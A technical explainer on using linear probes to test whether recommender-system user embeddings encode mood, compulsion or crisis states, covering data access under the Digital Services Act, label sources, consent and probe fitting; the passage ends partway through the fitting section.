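# Testing whether a recommender's user embeddings encode mood, compulsion or crisis, and whether its ranking relies on them

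## What user embeddings are and what a probe can ask of them

A recommender system is software that chooses which few posts, videos, songs or products to show a particular person from a stock too large for anyone to browse. Most large recommenders summarise each user as a *user embedding*, a vector (list) of perhaps a few hundred numbers that a machine-learning model computes from that person's past behaviour. No one assigns a meaning to the individual numbers. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) call such vectors dense and opaque, and note that auditing what one contains about a user is not straightforward. One simple tool for this, drawn from research on the insides of neural networks, is the *linear probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the user from the vector alone. Low mood, compulsive use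 and acute crisis are among the facts worth testing for, and they count as *vulnerability states* when they make a person easier to harm or exploit.

Suppose someone whose relationship ended last week is scrolling through short videos at three in the morning. The company behind the feed has never asked about anyone's love life, and its engineers trained the model only to predict the next click. But the person now visits later and stays longer, plays sad songs to the end, and scrolls past friends' holiday pictures in half a second. If people who behave like this tonight go on to click differently from people who don't, a model that encodes the pattern will make fewer errors. Training adjusts the model's numbers to reduce errors, so it tends to keep the pattern even if nothing in the process labels anyone "heartbroken".

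*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild form of this effect. When a member spends more than 15 seconds on the first post of a visit, long stays become more likely on later posts in that visit than on posts from other visits, so something about the visit carries over from post to post. LinkedIn's engineers shuffled the order of posts within each visit because the model could otherwise exploit reactions in training that it would not yet have when scoring a fresh page of posts. A passing condition therefore does help prediction, but the finding doesn't show that the condition was a mood.

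*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a study by Piazza and colleagues in which mood features improved predictions of how people would evaluate products, most of all for people with little history, while short-lived emotions only added noise. Mood was an explicit input in that study, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn an equivalent from clicks alone. User embeddings do capture more than they are trained to predict, though. In *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026), Vernier, Barlier and colleagues at the advertising company Teads trained an encoder to fill in masked events and then to predict clicks, and its output also improved a model that predicts who wins ad auctions.

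### The 2017 Facebook document

A 2017 story in the newspaper *The Australian* is why many people suspect platforms of reading their feelings. The newspaper had obtained a confidential document from Facebook's Australian office. According to SFist (2017), two executives there wrote it, reportedly for a pitch to a major bank. It purported to show advertisers how to reach users as young as 14 at "moments when young people need a confidence boost", and its list of detectable states included "anxious", "insecure" and "worthless". Facebook confirmed that the document was real (SiliconANGLE, *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids*, 2017).

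In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the article misleading and said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, used anonymous and aggregated data, and had never been used to target ads. Facebook did admit that the research had bypassed its review process. *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* (Bellens, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told US senators that the company had targeted teenagers based on their emotional state. Meta denied it again and pointed to its 2017 statement.

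All of this concerned inference that somebody had set up on purpose. Such a denial can be accurate and still leave the 3 a.m. case open, since in that case nobody built a mood detector and no advertiser can buy one. Reading the code would not settle it either. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of recommender code that the social network X had made public by 2025, and listed 13 points at which the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. Even complete code would show only how the embeddings are trained, so one has to measure the embeddings themselves to learn what they encode.

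### From a history to a ranked list

User embeddings are computed from a log of what each user saw and did. LinkedIn's model takes up to 1,000 of the latest posts that a member has seen, each followed by the member's reaction to it. Systems differ in what they record about time, which matters for detecting that someone is awake at 3 a.m. Meta's *SilverTorch* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes the timestamp with the user's other features, so the hour of the night can enter the vector directly. The only time input to the Teads encoder is the interval between each event and the latest one. The encoder can detect a burst of activity from these intervals, but not whether it happened in the middle of the night.

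A neural network, the *user tower*, turns the user's history and any other data the company supplies about them into the user embedding **u**. A second network, the *item tower*, turns each item *i* into an item vector **v**ᵢ. To find candidates, the system computes the dot product of **u** and **v**ᵢ by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

match(*i*) = **u** · **v**ᵢ = Σⱼ uⱼ vᵢⱼ

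The system keeps the items with high dot products. This step, called *retrieval*, has to use little computation per item because the catalog is so large. Xue and colleagues tested their system on catalogs of 10 million and 80 million items. The search reduces these to on the order of 10,000 items, and another network cuts that to about 1,000. According to Bekavac and Mayer, X gathers about 1,700 posts per request, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user doesn't follow.

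A slower and more accurate model, the *ranker*, then estimates for each candidate how likely the user is to take each of several actions. In the documentation of its feed, X (2026) lists 15 of them, among them liking, replying, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system combines the estimates into one score:

score(*i*) = Σₖ mₖ · P(action *k* | user, item *i*)

The company chooses the multipliers mₖ. X uses positive multipliers for likes and shares and negative ones for blocks and reports. Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that X did not publish the values with its January 2026 release. X also applies fixed rules before and after it computes this sum. Before scoring, it drops posts the user has already seen; before sorting, it lowers the scores of repeated authors; and afterwards, it removes posts that turn out to be deleted, spam or violent. The *ranking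 policy* is this whole process, which turns the user's representation and a set of candidates into the ordered list.

The ranker doesn't have to use the same user vector as the retrieval stage. X's ranker, for example, computes its own representation of the user from the engagement history and the candidate posts. A trace of low mood in the retrieval vector could therefore affect which posts become candidates but not their order, while a trace in the ranker's representation could affect only the order.

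### Where a user representation can be read

An auditor with access to the system can extract a vector at several points. The simplest is the *embedding table*, a matrix in which a user's ID selects a row. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (2025) describes a more general form, in which an ID selects several rows and the model adds them up. Such tables can hold fewer rows than there are IDs. When Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, used the usual hashing method to fit the users of a public film-rating dataset into a smaller table, 7.73 per cent of user IDs collided. Colliding users shared an embedding, so a probe would give the same result for each of them. Monolith, a system from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, avoids this by giving every ID its own entry.

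The most natural place to look is the output of the user tower, because the model takes the dot product of this vector with the item vectors. What a probe can find there depends on what the encoder received. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026), from the Russian company Yandex, distinguishes encoders that receive only the user's history, encoders that also receive the context of the request, such as page and device, and encoders that run again for every candidate ad. Yandex chose the second kind. A probe on that kind of vector might detect from the request context that the user is on a phone, whereas a probe on a history-only vector could detect this only through the user's past behaviour.

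Some recommenders process a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model processes text. They compute a *hidden state*, an internal vector, at every position, so an auditor can follow one person event by event through a night. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) describes a design that takes the dot product of the hidden state at each step directly with the item vectors, so the hidden state is in effect a user embedding for that moment. LinkedIn's model is less convenient to audit because it alternates posts and reactions in its input and keeps only the outputs at the posts, so each output mixes the member's past with the post on the screen.

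The ranker's last layers combine user and item features completely. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest ranker whose final layers merge the features of the user, the current image and the candidate into one embedding, which the ranker uses to predict clicks, saves and long clicks. This embedding is the closest to the ranking decision, but it represents a user and an item together. To compare users, an auditor therefore has to score the same candidates for all of them. Otherwise, the probe may only detect that sad people are shown sad videos.

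### Which vectors can follow a change of hours

Psychologists distinguish a *state*, how a person is now (such as low mood tonight), from a *trait*, how that person usually is (such as proneness to depression). Whether a user embedding can encode a state depends on which events go into it and when the system last computed it.

A little arithmetic shows how much the choice of events matters. Kozaczuk and colleagues show that if an embedding is an average over single interactions, it is approximately a weighted sum of typical behaviour patterns, each weighted by its share of the user's activity. Write **d**_usual for the pattern of the person's ordinary evenings and **d**_night for the pattern of this one. Then

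**u** ≈ (1 − α) **d**_usual + α **d**_night

where α is the share of tonight's interactions among all those in the average. If the person has watched 40 videos since midnight, α is 0.04 in an average over the last 1,000 interactions and 0.4 in an average over the last 100. Sequence models are not plain averages and tend to lean towards recent events, so their vectors may move further than this.

The online fashion shop Zalando has both kinds of vector. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (Dzhoha and Malykh, 2026) describes a user tower that computes its output in real time from the last 100 interactions, for "what now", and a long-term vector for "who" the user is, which averages over the past year but leaves out the most recent 60 days. α for last week's breakup is therefore exactly zero in the long-term vector. A probe could still predict tonight's mood from that vector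 to some degree, because people who are often low are more likely to be low tonight, but that information would be about the trait.

Yandex's ad system combines two vectors for each user. A large model encodes the user's long history offline, and its pipeline takes about two days to process the logs and deliver the vector. The system caches this vector and updates it when the user clicks an ad, and otherwise once a week. A small model encodes the user's latest events at the moment of the request, and another network merges the two vectors into one. Probing the two vectors separately is far more informative than probing the merged one, because a crisis that began this evening can show up only in the small model's vector. But the small model takes a fixed number of events regardless of their age, so for someone who visits twice a month, its input may include events from well before the crisis.

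A vector that draws on recent events can also be out of date. In *PinnerFormer*, Pancha, Leskovec and colleagues (2022) compared Pinterest embeddings generated once a day with embeddings generated after every action, and trained the daily ones to predict long-term engagement to reduce the effect of the delay. Airbnb also computes its guests' sequence embeddings periodically, and *JourneyFormer* (2026) describes the delay as a possible benefit, because listings are then less likely to disappear between one search and the next. A state that lasts for hours can begin and end between two updates.

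Rows in an embedding table change only through training. For neural recommenders that usually takes hours, according to Garcia (2026), in *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation*. Monolith trains continuously and sends changed rows to the live system every few minutes, on the grounds that a user's interest can shift "every next minute". But each update only slightly changes a row that months of earlier behaviour may have shaped. The hidden states of a sequence model that receives tonight's events are more likely to capture a user's state at 3 a.m., as is a *session embedding*, a vector computed from the current visit or the latest actions. The strictest session embedding comes from what *Compositions of Variant Experts for Integrating Short-Term and Long-Term Preferences* (2025) calls a short-term preference model, whose only information about the user is the current session.

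### The linear probe

To build a probe, an auditor collects the vectors **u** of many users from the finished recommender, which stays frozen throughout. Each vector needs a label *y* from some outside source, for instance 1 if the person reported low mood that evening and 0 if not. The probe is the function

p̂ = σ(**w** · **u** + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here **w** is a list of weights, one for each entry of the embedding, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1, so that p̂ serves as the estimated probability of the state. With **u** = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), **w** = (0.2, 0.1, 0.9) and b = −2, the sum is −0.22 and the probability about 0.45. Fitting means choosing **w** and b to minimise the cross-entropy, a measure of error that punishes confident mistakes heavily:

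L = −Σ [ y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂) ]

For a label on a scale, such as a questionnaire score, the auditor drops σ and fits an ordinary linear regression. In either case, the auditor judges the probe by its performance on people or times not used in the fitting.

Recommender engineers already use probes for less sensitive purposes. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) tests whether a linear classifier, given only image embeddings, can pick the most popular of the images competing to represent a film or series more often than random choice would. The classifier receives no title or cast list, so if it succeeds, the information must have been in the embeddings. In research on language models, *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trains a separate probe at each of 29 levels of a network to find where emotion categories emerge. An auditor could do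 the same at each stage of a recommender, or after each event of a single night.

The probe is restricted to a weighted sum for two reasons. A more powerful classifier might infer the state by combining scattered hints, so its success would reveal less about how the embedding is organised. The second reason is specific to recommenders. Retrieval also takes a weighted sum of the entries of **u**, with the item vector supplying the weights, so **w** has the form of an item vector for an imaginary post that the system would recommend chiefly to people in low spirits. Anything a linear probe can read from the retrieval vector is therefore also available to the dot product, though there may not be a real item that points in that direction. If the probe fails, the embedding may still contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

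### Encoded, relied on, harmful

A probe on the 3 a.m. user's vector can support only the claim that the state is *encoded*, meaning that the probe can predict the state from vectors for people or times that weren't in its training data. This is a correlation between vectors and labels, and it doesn't show what the recommender does with the vectors.

The ranking *relies on* the state if changing this information in the representation, and nothing else, changes the ranking. A probe score cannot establish this causal claim, because later stages of the system may give the information no weight. Testing it requires altering the vector and checking how the ranking changes. Facebook's 2017 statement relied on much the same distinction. The company denied that anyone had used an analyst's research on how young people express their emotions on the platform to target ads, but it did not deny that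 the research had taken place.

To say that this reliance harms someone is a further claim, because it means the person ends up worse off than under a ranking without it. A feed that responds to low mood might put a close friend's message at the top, or it might show breakup videos until dawn. Both count as reliance under the definition above. To judge whether either is harmful, researchers need to know what the ranking promotes and how the person fares afterwards, and the embedding contains neither. A recommender can also cause harm without this reliance. If it has no user embeddings and shows everyone the same distressing clip, it can still hurt a viewer who is in no condition to see it.

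## Obtaining embeddings and labels for the same people

To fit a probe, an auditor needs records that combine a user's vector, the time the recommender computed it, and outside evidence of how the person felt around then. Such records are scarce because recommender companies seldom ask users how they feel, and psychologists, who do ask people, don't have the companies' vectors.

*MeloTune* (2026) describes a music app whose research log comes close to what an auditor would want. The log records every play, skip and pause, along with the time, the track, any mood the listener has entered, and the model's prediction at that moment. But the listeners are the paper's first author and volunteers testing the app. And if the app feeds the entered moods to its model, a probe would recover little more than what the listener had just entered.

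The auditor has to save each vector when the label comes in, because companies overwrite user embeddings, in some systems within minutes. To recompute an old vector, one needs both the old log and the old version of the model. A newer version won't do, even if it recommends exactly the same things. Suppose retraining happens to turn all user and item vectors by the same rotation R. Then

(R**u**) · (R**v**ᵢ) = **u** · **v**ᵢ

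so every match stays the same, but the probe's weights **w** still point in the direction where the state used to be. Real retraining changes more than this. The auditor should therefore collect all the labels while one version is running, or fit a separate probe to each version.

### Access to a platform's own embeddings

The platform's staff have the easiest access. They can show users a one-question survey in the app and save each user's embedding at the moment of the answer, even for a million people. But the company decides what to ask and whether anyone outside learns the result. The main check on such work is the company's internal review, which Facebook's 2017 research on young people's emotions bypassed.

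In the EU, regulators can obtain access under the Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules apply to *very large online platforms*, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to public health and minors. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the act names recommender design as a factor in these risks. Under Article 40(3), regulators can make a platform explain how its recommender works, and Article 72 allows the European Commission to order access to a platform's databases and algorithms. The Commission could therefore obtain both the embeddings and the model that computes them.

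Independent researchers have a narrower right under Article 40(4), which entitles *vetted researchers* to the data they need to study systemic risks. To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. It is unsettled whether "data" includes embeddings and model weights. Bekavac and Mayer observe that the act doesn't name source code, though nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it. The same is true of embeddings and weights. The case for embeddings is fairly strong, because a stored user embedding is a database entry about a person, and the Commission's 2025 data access rules give data used to personalise recommendations as an example of what researchers can request. The case for weights is weaker, because they describe the model rather than any user. In both cases, the platform can ask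 the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

A narrow request probably has the best chance. Bekavac and Mayer list the specific material that a vetted researcher would have to request for each mechanism in X's code whose effect they couldn't establish. An auditor could ask for the user embeddings of 2,000 consenting participants at stated times, and offer to run the probe on secure servers so that the vectors never leave them. Platforms may still resist. One of the three breaches for which the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 concerned researchers' access to data. These access rights also don't extend to smaller services, such as a gambling site with two million customers.

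### Training a recommender on public or donated logs

An auditor without access to a platform can train a recommender on a public log and probe that recommender instead. Public logs are large enough for this. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) uses KuaiRand, a log from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, which after filtering had 56 million interactions from 7,601 users, more than 7,000 per person. KuaiRand records watch time, likes, comments and reports of unwanted videos, but not the platform's ranking scores or the order in which it recommended the videos. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (Shang and Li, 2025) provides the behaviour of 10,000 volunteers on 153,561 videos, together with user attributes and video content.

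Such logs lack the labels the auditor needs, and nobody can now ask those Kuaishou users how they felt while they were watching. Studies that do ask people usually have a few hundred participants, too few to train a good recommender. The auditor can instead train the model on a large public log and then run its encoder on the histories of a small labelled group. This requires the two groups to have used largely the same items, which is easier to arrange with music than with short videos, because people play the same songs for decades and most short videos disappear from feeds within days.

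People can also donate their own logs. EU law entitles them to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they may give to researchers. In *Beyond Screen Time*, Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.6 million events from 1,972 people who used *one sec*, an app that interrupts the opening of distracting apps. These logs record when each person tried to open an app but not what they then watched, so they could supplement a viewing history but not replace it. They also cover only the apps each participant had chosen to restrict. Donation also loses participants. Of the 400 Danish teenagers who enrolled, 312 managed to install the app and its automations, and 243 remained in the analysis.

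If a probe succeeds on a home-made recommender, viewing histories contain enough information for a model of that kind to encode the state. TikTok's or Spotify's model may not have learned to encode it, because those companies train their models on different data and for different goals.

### X's 2026 release

X has published a small working version of Phoenix, the model that retrieves and ranks posts, which lets outsiders probe something closer to a real platform's system. It is in X's official GitHub repository, xai-org/x-algorithm. This repository is separate from the older one that Bekavac and Mayer audited, so their list of 13 missing components does not apply to it. According to Heise, the first release in January 2026 contained neither the model's parameters nor its training data. X added the small trained version on 15 May.

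The archive described in *Phoenix*, the model's README file, contains a retrieval network and a ranking network. Each has 3 MB of network parameters and 1.4 GB of embedding tables, with a million rows each for users, posts and authors. The archive also includes the settings of the hash functions that assign IDs to rows, vectors for about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour window, and an example history of three sports posts. X trained the small model on the same live engagement data as its production model and then froze it.

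According to the README, the model has 128 numbers per embedding and four layers, but the repository's main page gives 256 numbers and two layers. The file sizes are more consistent with the README. Three million rows of 128 numbers, at the usual four bytes per number, take up about 1.5 billion bytes, or 1.4 GB if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes. Rows of 256 numbers would take up twice as much, unless X stored each number in two bytes. An auditor can settle this by opening the configuration file in the archive.

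X still hasn't released the production model, which has more layers and wider embeddings, and the archive contains no data from real users. An auditor would have to recruit X users, ask them for their histories and mood reports, and convert each history into a list of up to 127 posts, each with its author and the user's actions on it. The retrieval network would then turn the list into a user embedding.

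Several things would weaken such a test. The documented inputs don't include the time of day, so the model could not directly detect that someone was scrolling at 3 a.m. One of the possible actions is lingering on a post, and users have no record of their own showing where they lingered. The frozen tables also go out of date quickly. The hash function assigns a row to any post ID, but for a post published after the freeze, that row reflects only other posts that share it. Users share rows too. Each user ID selects two of the million rows, so for every 100 million accounts, about 200 share each row. Most information about a person's state would therefore have to come from the history.

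A failed probe on the small model does not show that the production model lacks the state, because the production model is larger. A successful probe would be more informative, since X trained both models on the same data, although the larger model might still represent the state differently. The sports posts are enough to run the retrieval step, but they can't be used to check whether a heartbroken user gets breakup posts.

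### Labels for low mood

The best label for a person's mood at a given moment is a short self-report, repeated over days or weeks. In this method, which psychologists call *experience sampling*, people answer the question "How do you feel right now?" on their phones several times a day, using a scale. The auditor pairs each answer with the last embedding computed before the question appeared. A later embedding might reflect what the person did because of the mood, or even because of the question.

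The base rate, the share of answers that count as low, depends on where the auditor draws the line. If "low" means the lowest fifth of each person's own answers, the base rate is 20 per cent by construction. A habitually gloomy person then has the same share of low answers as a cheerful one, so the label reflects changes in mood rather than temperament. A single answer is noisy, and asking people about their mood five times a day may change how they feel. The people who feel worst are also likely to skip the question. Researchers seldom send prompts at 3 a.m., to avoid waking people, so an auditor interested in that hour should have the question appear when someone opens the app.

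*EEG-SVRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combined short-video logs with self-reports, but the self-reports covered something slightly different, people's responses to individual videos. Thirty students watched 3,657 videos on a real platform in a laboratory while wearing caps that recorded their brain activity. After each 15-minute session, they rated every video from 1 to 5 on six scales, including how pleasant and how intense the emotion was. Pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.51 with liking the video. Recommender models that used only the identities of the student and the video predicted pleasantness ratings with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, and likes with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73. *AUROC* is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

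These ratings describe reactions to videos. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* distinguishes such *emotions*, which are short responses to something specific, from *moods*, which are more diffuse and last longer. A student in a bad mood may still enjoy a funny video. The students also used new accounts with only ten hours of preferences, so the platform's embeddings for them would have differed from those of long-standing users. But some sessions showed randomly chosen videos, unaffected by the student's past behaviour, which makes it easier to separate a person's reactions from the feed's choices.

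Most other studies use questionnaires that cover weeks. In the *PHQ-9*, a standard depression questionnaire, people report how often they had each of nine symptoms over the past 14 days, and researchers usually count a score of 10 or more as depressed. This cut-off correctly identifies 88 per cent of people with major depression and 88 per cent of people without it, according to Ahmed and Ahmed (2023), in *A Fast and Minimal System to Identify Depression Using Smartphones*. In a sample of 1,000 people of whom 100 have major depression, it would label 88 of those 100 as depressed, along with 108 people who don't have major depression. More than half of the positive labels used to train a probe would therefore be wrong.

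Ahmed and Ahmed tested whether phone use predicts the PHQ-9 label. In 2020, 100 students in Bangladesh installed an app that read seven days of stored records of which apps they had opened and when. The best model correctly identified 42 of the 51 depressed students, and 75 per cent of the students it flagged were depressed. Patterns of use over the day contributed more to the model's predictions than total use did, which fits the idea that late-night scrolling is informative. But about half the sample was depressed. In a population where one person in ten is depressed, the same error rates would mean that only about 24 per cent of those flagged were depressed. The researchers recruited the students through their own contacts and university teachers, and 87 per cent were male. The questionnaire also covered a week for which there were no phone records.

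### What Last.fm histories reveal about distress

The music service Last.fm keeps a long public record of what its users play, so it is one of the few places where researchers have linked the kind of data a recommender uses to a measure of distress. For *Tag2Risk*, Surana, Goyal and colleagues (2020) recruited 541 listeners through Last.fm groups on Reddit and Facebook, who filled in the *K10*, ten questions about symptoms of anxiety and depression over roughly the past month. The researchers put the 142 people who scored 29 or more in an at-risk group and the 193 who scored below 20 in a no-risk group.

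They then took each person's most-played songs and the tags that Last.fm users had given those songs, such as "lonely" or "dreamy". Tags related to sadness had a median weight of 1.17 per cent in the at-risk group's listening and 0.91 per cent in the other group's. To predict which group a listener belonged to, the researchers averaged the tags' word vectors into one vector of 300 numbers per person, which is roughly similar to a user embedding. Their best classifier was right for 66.4 per cent of people.

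That result is modest, because assigning everyone to the no-risk group would have been right 57.6 per cent of the time. The study also made the task easier than a real one by leaving out the 206 people with middling scores, who are the hardest to classify. An auditor who does the same should expect the probe to do worse on ordinary users.

Surana, Goyal and Alluri (2020) studied the same people again in *Static and Dynamic Measures of Active Music Listening as Indicators of Depression Risk*, looking at how much they listened and how the sound of their music changed over time. K10 scores correlated at 0.16 with both the number of listening sessions and repeating songs within a session, and at 0.11 with the number of plays. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in scores. The average sound of the music, such as its loudness or tempo, did not differ significantly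 between the groups.

The researchers also found that the share of sad-sounding music carried over from one session to the next slightly more in people with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.1. This was one of 24 such measures of change. Three of them passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, and about one would be expected to pass by chance. The researchers ran a permutation test, which shuffles the scores 10,000 times to see how large a correlation can arise by chance, but they ran it on each correlation separately, which does not correct for testing so many.

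The timing limits the evidence either study provides about states. The histories run from three months before the questionnaire to three months after it, while the K10 covers about four of those 26 weeks. A listener who was miserable in March could be classified as at-risk based on songs from May. The labels therefore mostly identify people who tend to be distressed, and a probe trained on them would predict a trait. An auditor who reuses the histories should at least cut them off at the date of the questionnaire.

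The sample also leaves many people out. It required at least a year of active use, 82 per cent of the listeners were men, and their average age was 25. People who stop listening to music when depressed would rarely appear in it. Neither study used a recommender's vectors. A sequence model trained on millions of listeners could extract more from the same plays than tags and averages do, so a probe might find a stronger relationship than these weak correlations.

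### Labels for compulsive use

Questionnaires about loss of control and its consequences give a better label for compulsion than hours of use. A retired person may watch videos all afternoon and be content, while someone else loses sleep every night over 40 minutes they had meant to skip. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has six questions about the past year, including how often the person tried to cut down without success. The Problem Gambling Severity Index has nine questions about the past 12 months, including whether the person bet more than they could afford to lose. A score of 8 or more out of 27 counts as problem gambling.

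Because both scales cover a year, their labels suit a long-term user vector better than one for a single evening. National surveys tend to find problem gambling in about 1 per cent of adults, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 50 cases, though the share is higher among people who gamble online. Problematic social media use has no agreed diagnosis, and its base rate depends heavily on the cut-off. People underreport on these scales out of shame, and some don't recognise that they have a problem. The heaviest users may also lack the time to answer surveys.

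Gambling sites have data that can be tied more closely to particular days. They record every deposit, bet and withdrawal, and in many countries customers can *self-exclude*, which means asking the site to block them for months or years. A self-exclusion is dated and usually reflects the person's own judgement that they have lost control, so the preceding weeks are probably when they were playing compulsively. But most people with a gambling problem never self-exclude, some just move to another site, and a few customers use the option because they are annoyed with the company.

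The logs of Schmitt and colleagues suggest a label for compulsive social media use that is precise to the minute. People using *one sec* had asked to be interrupted when they opened certain apps. A German group of 262 people aged 14 to 25 still went on to open the app in 64 per cent of 200,889 attempts. Opening an app despite one's own barrier is closer to compulsion than opening it freely, especially at the tenth attempt in an hour, but it is an imperfect sign because the person may have a message to answer. These users had also noticed that they used their phones too much and done something about it, so the logs leave out people who don't notice.

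Routine data cleaning can remove the people most relevant to a study of compulsion. In their largest group, Schmitt and colleagues excluded 83 people whose recorded usage was more than two standard deviations above the mean. These people made up 5 per cent of the participants but accounted for 22 per cent of the events. Excluding them is reasonable for describing typical phone use, but in a study of compulsion they need a closer look first.

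### Labels for acute crisis

An acute crisis, such as a night when someone is close to suicide, is harder to label because it is rare and may be over in hours. If one user in 1,000 has such a crisis in a given month, the log of 10,000 people that Shang and Li published would contain about ten cases a month, and the sample of Schmitt and colleagues about two. At that rate, an auditor would need half a million users willing to share both their embeddings and evidence of any crisis to get 500 cases in a month. In practice, only a large platform or a national health system can reach such numbers. Recruiting through clinics yields more cases per participant, but patients differ from other users in many ways, including how much time they spend at home with a phone.

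Clinical records are the most reliable evidence that a crisis took place, but they show when someone arrived at a hospital or saw a doctor, which may be days after the crisis was at its worst. They also omit everyone who never sought care, and clinicians may record an overdose as an accident. The last question of the PHQ-9, about how often the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, can identify some of the people these records miss. But it covers only the past two weeks, and many people will not admit to such thoughts.

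Contact with a helpline could label a crisis with an exact time, but many helplines promise anonymity, and linking a call to a social media account would break that promise. A platform can instead log when users tap the helpline number in its own app, though some of them are worried about a friend rather than themselves. If the platform shows the number only to people who have searched for certain words, the sample will omit people in crisis who never search for those words.

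Search terms are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are also easy to misread, more so than any other kind. Someone who looks up a method of suicide may be in danger, writing an essay or trying to follow the plot of a series. People in danger may use coded spellings to get past filters, or not search at all. Searches made on the platform itself are also flawed as labels if the recommender takes them as input.

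### Circular labels

A label is circular if someone could compute it from the same log the recommender uses. Suppose an auditor labels everyone who watched ten or more sad videos this week as in a low mood, and the probe predicts this label almost perfectly. The user embedding summarizes what people watched, so the probe has only recovered viewing history.

For example, suppose 20 per cent of users watched ten or more sad videos, and 30 per cent of those users were in a low mood, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. A probe that predicts the viewing label perfectly would have an AUROC of 1.0 for that label but only about 0.55 for the users' actual moods, which is barely better than chance.

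Many less obvious labels are also circular. Gambling sites flag customers as at risk based on large deposits and play at night, so a probe trained on those flags learns the site's formula. Mood labels that a language model infers from people's posts are circular if the recommender also uses those posts. The sadness tags in *Tag2Risk* would also be circular if an auditor treated them as the listener's mood, but Surana and colleagues avoided this by comparing them with K10 scores.

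Taking the label from a later period does not fully solve the problem. If the vector comes from Monday and the label is "watched sad videos on Tuesday", the probe is making a real prediction, but only of behaviour, which recommenders are built to predict. Only evidence from outside the log can connect the vector to mood, compulsion or crisis. Circular labels are useful only for checking the setup. If a probe cannot identify who watched sad videos, the auditor has probably matched the vectors to the wrong people or times.

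### Consent

To train a probe for mood, compulsion or crisis, researchers must link some of the most sensitive facts about a person to a detailed record of their behaviour. EU law treats health data as a special category, and researchers usually rely on explicit consent to use it. *MeloTune* asks for this consent on a separate screen before any logging starts, and listeners can later withdraw and delete their sessions. Deleting records doesn't remove their effect on the weights of a probe that has already been trained, so the auditor should tell participants this in advance or refit the probe without the deleted records.

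Removing names gives little protection. Schmitt and colleagues tried to match unlabelled activity traces to the right participant using little more than which apps people had opened and when, and their first guess was correct for 15 to 22 per cent of people. A user embedding summarises far more information, so auditors should treat embeddings with mood labels as identifiable health records even if they contain no names.

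*Lyrically Speaking* (2024), which reuses the 541 Last.fm histories, notes that participants gave informed consent, that the researchers promised them confidentiality, and that the analysis was at group level so that nobody could identify individuals. A probe assigns a score to each person, which the original consent may not cover. Researchers would need to check this before training one on these histories, or ask the listeners for new consent.

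Keeping participation voluntary also takes care. Several of the Bangladeshi students joined through their university teachers, and a student may find it hard to refuse a teacher. In the Danish study, teenagers aged 15 or under needed a parent's permission, which protects them but probably excludes those who are hiding their distress from their parents. Schmitt and colleagues also cite an American study in which teenagers largely forgot that the tracking app was on their phones. Forgetting lets people behave naturally, but they can't decide to stop tracking they have forgotten, so an occasional reminder is fairer.

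For crisis labels, the auditor should ask for consent while the person is well and agree with them on what will happen if an answer suggests danger. A study that asks about suicidal thoughts needs someone on duty who can respond at any hour, because a participant may need help before the next data download.

The platform should not learn the answers either, since it could use them to build its own detector. One solution is for the platform to upload embeddings to a secure server under random codes, and for the researchers to upload labels under the same codes. The server releases only the results, so neither side receives the other's data.

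## Training the probe and reading its score

Suppose 2,000 volunteers have each answered a mood question on 30 evenings, and an auditor has saved a user embedding for each of the 60,000 answers. Fitting a linear probe to this data takes seconds on a laptop. The auditor is more likely to make a mistake when arranging the data or interpreting the score.

### Fitting the probe

After freezing the recommender and pairing each answer with the user's last embedding from before the question, the auditor sets aside a test set before computing anything from the data. The test set should contain every answer from some of the volunteers, for instance 400 of the 2,000. A person's embeddings on neighbouring evenings are often nearly identical, because they summarise almost the same history. If the auditor split the 60,000 answers at random, almost every test embedding would have a near-copy from the same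 person in the training set. The probe could then score well by matching people to their usual answers, even if the embeddings encoded nothing about mood that generalised to other people.

The test answers should also come from later dates than the training answers, because the catalogue changes and a probe that depends on February's hits may fail in June. With both restrictions, the auditor trains on the first 20 evenings of 1,600 people and tests on the last 10 evenings of the other 400. This leaves 24,000 of the 60,000 answers out of the main test, but it ensures that a high score can't come from the probe having seen the same people or weeks in training.

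Next, the auditor standardises each entry of the embedding, using its mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ in the training set:

zⱼ = (uⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

The probe takes **z** in place of **u**. To fit it, the auditor adds a penalty on large weights to the cross-entropy L:

L + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

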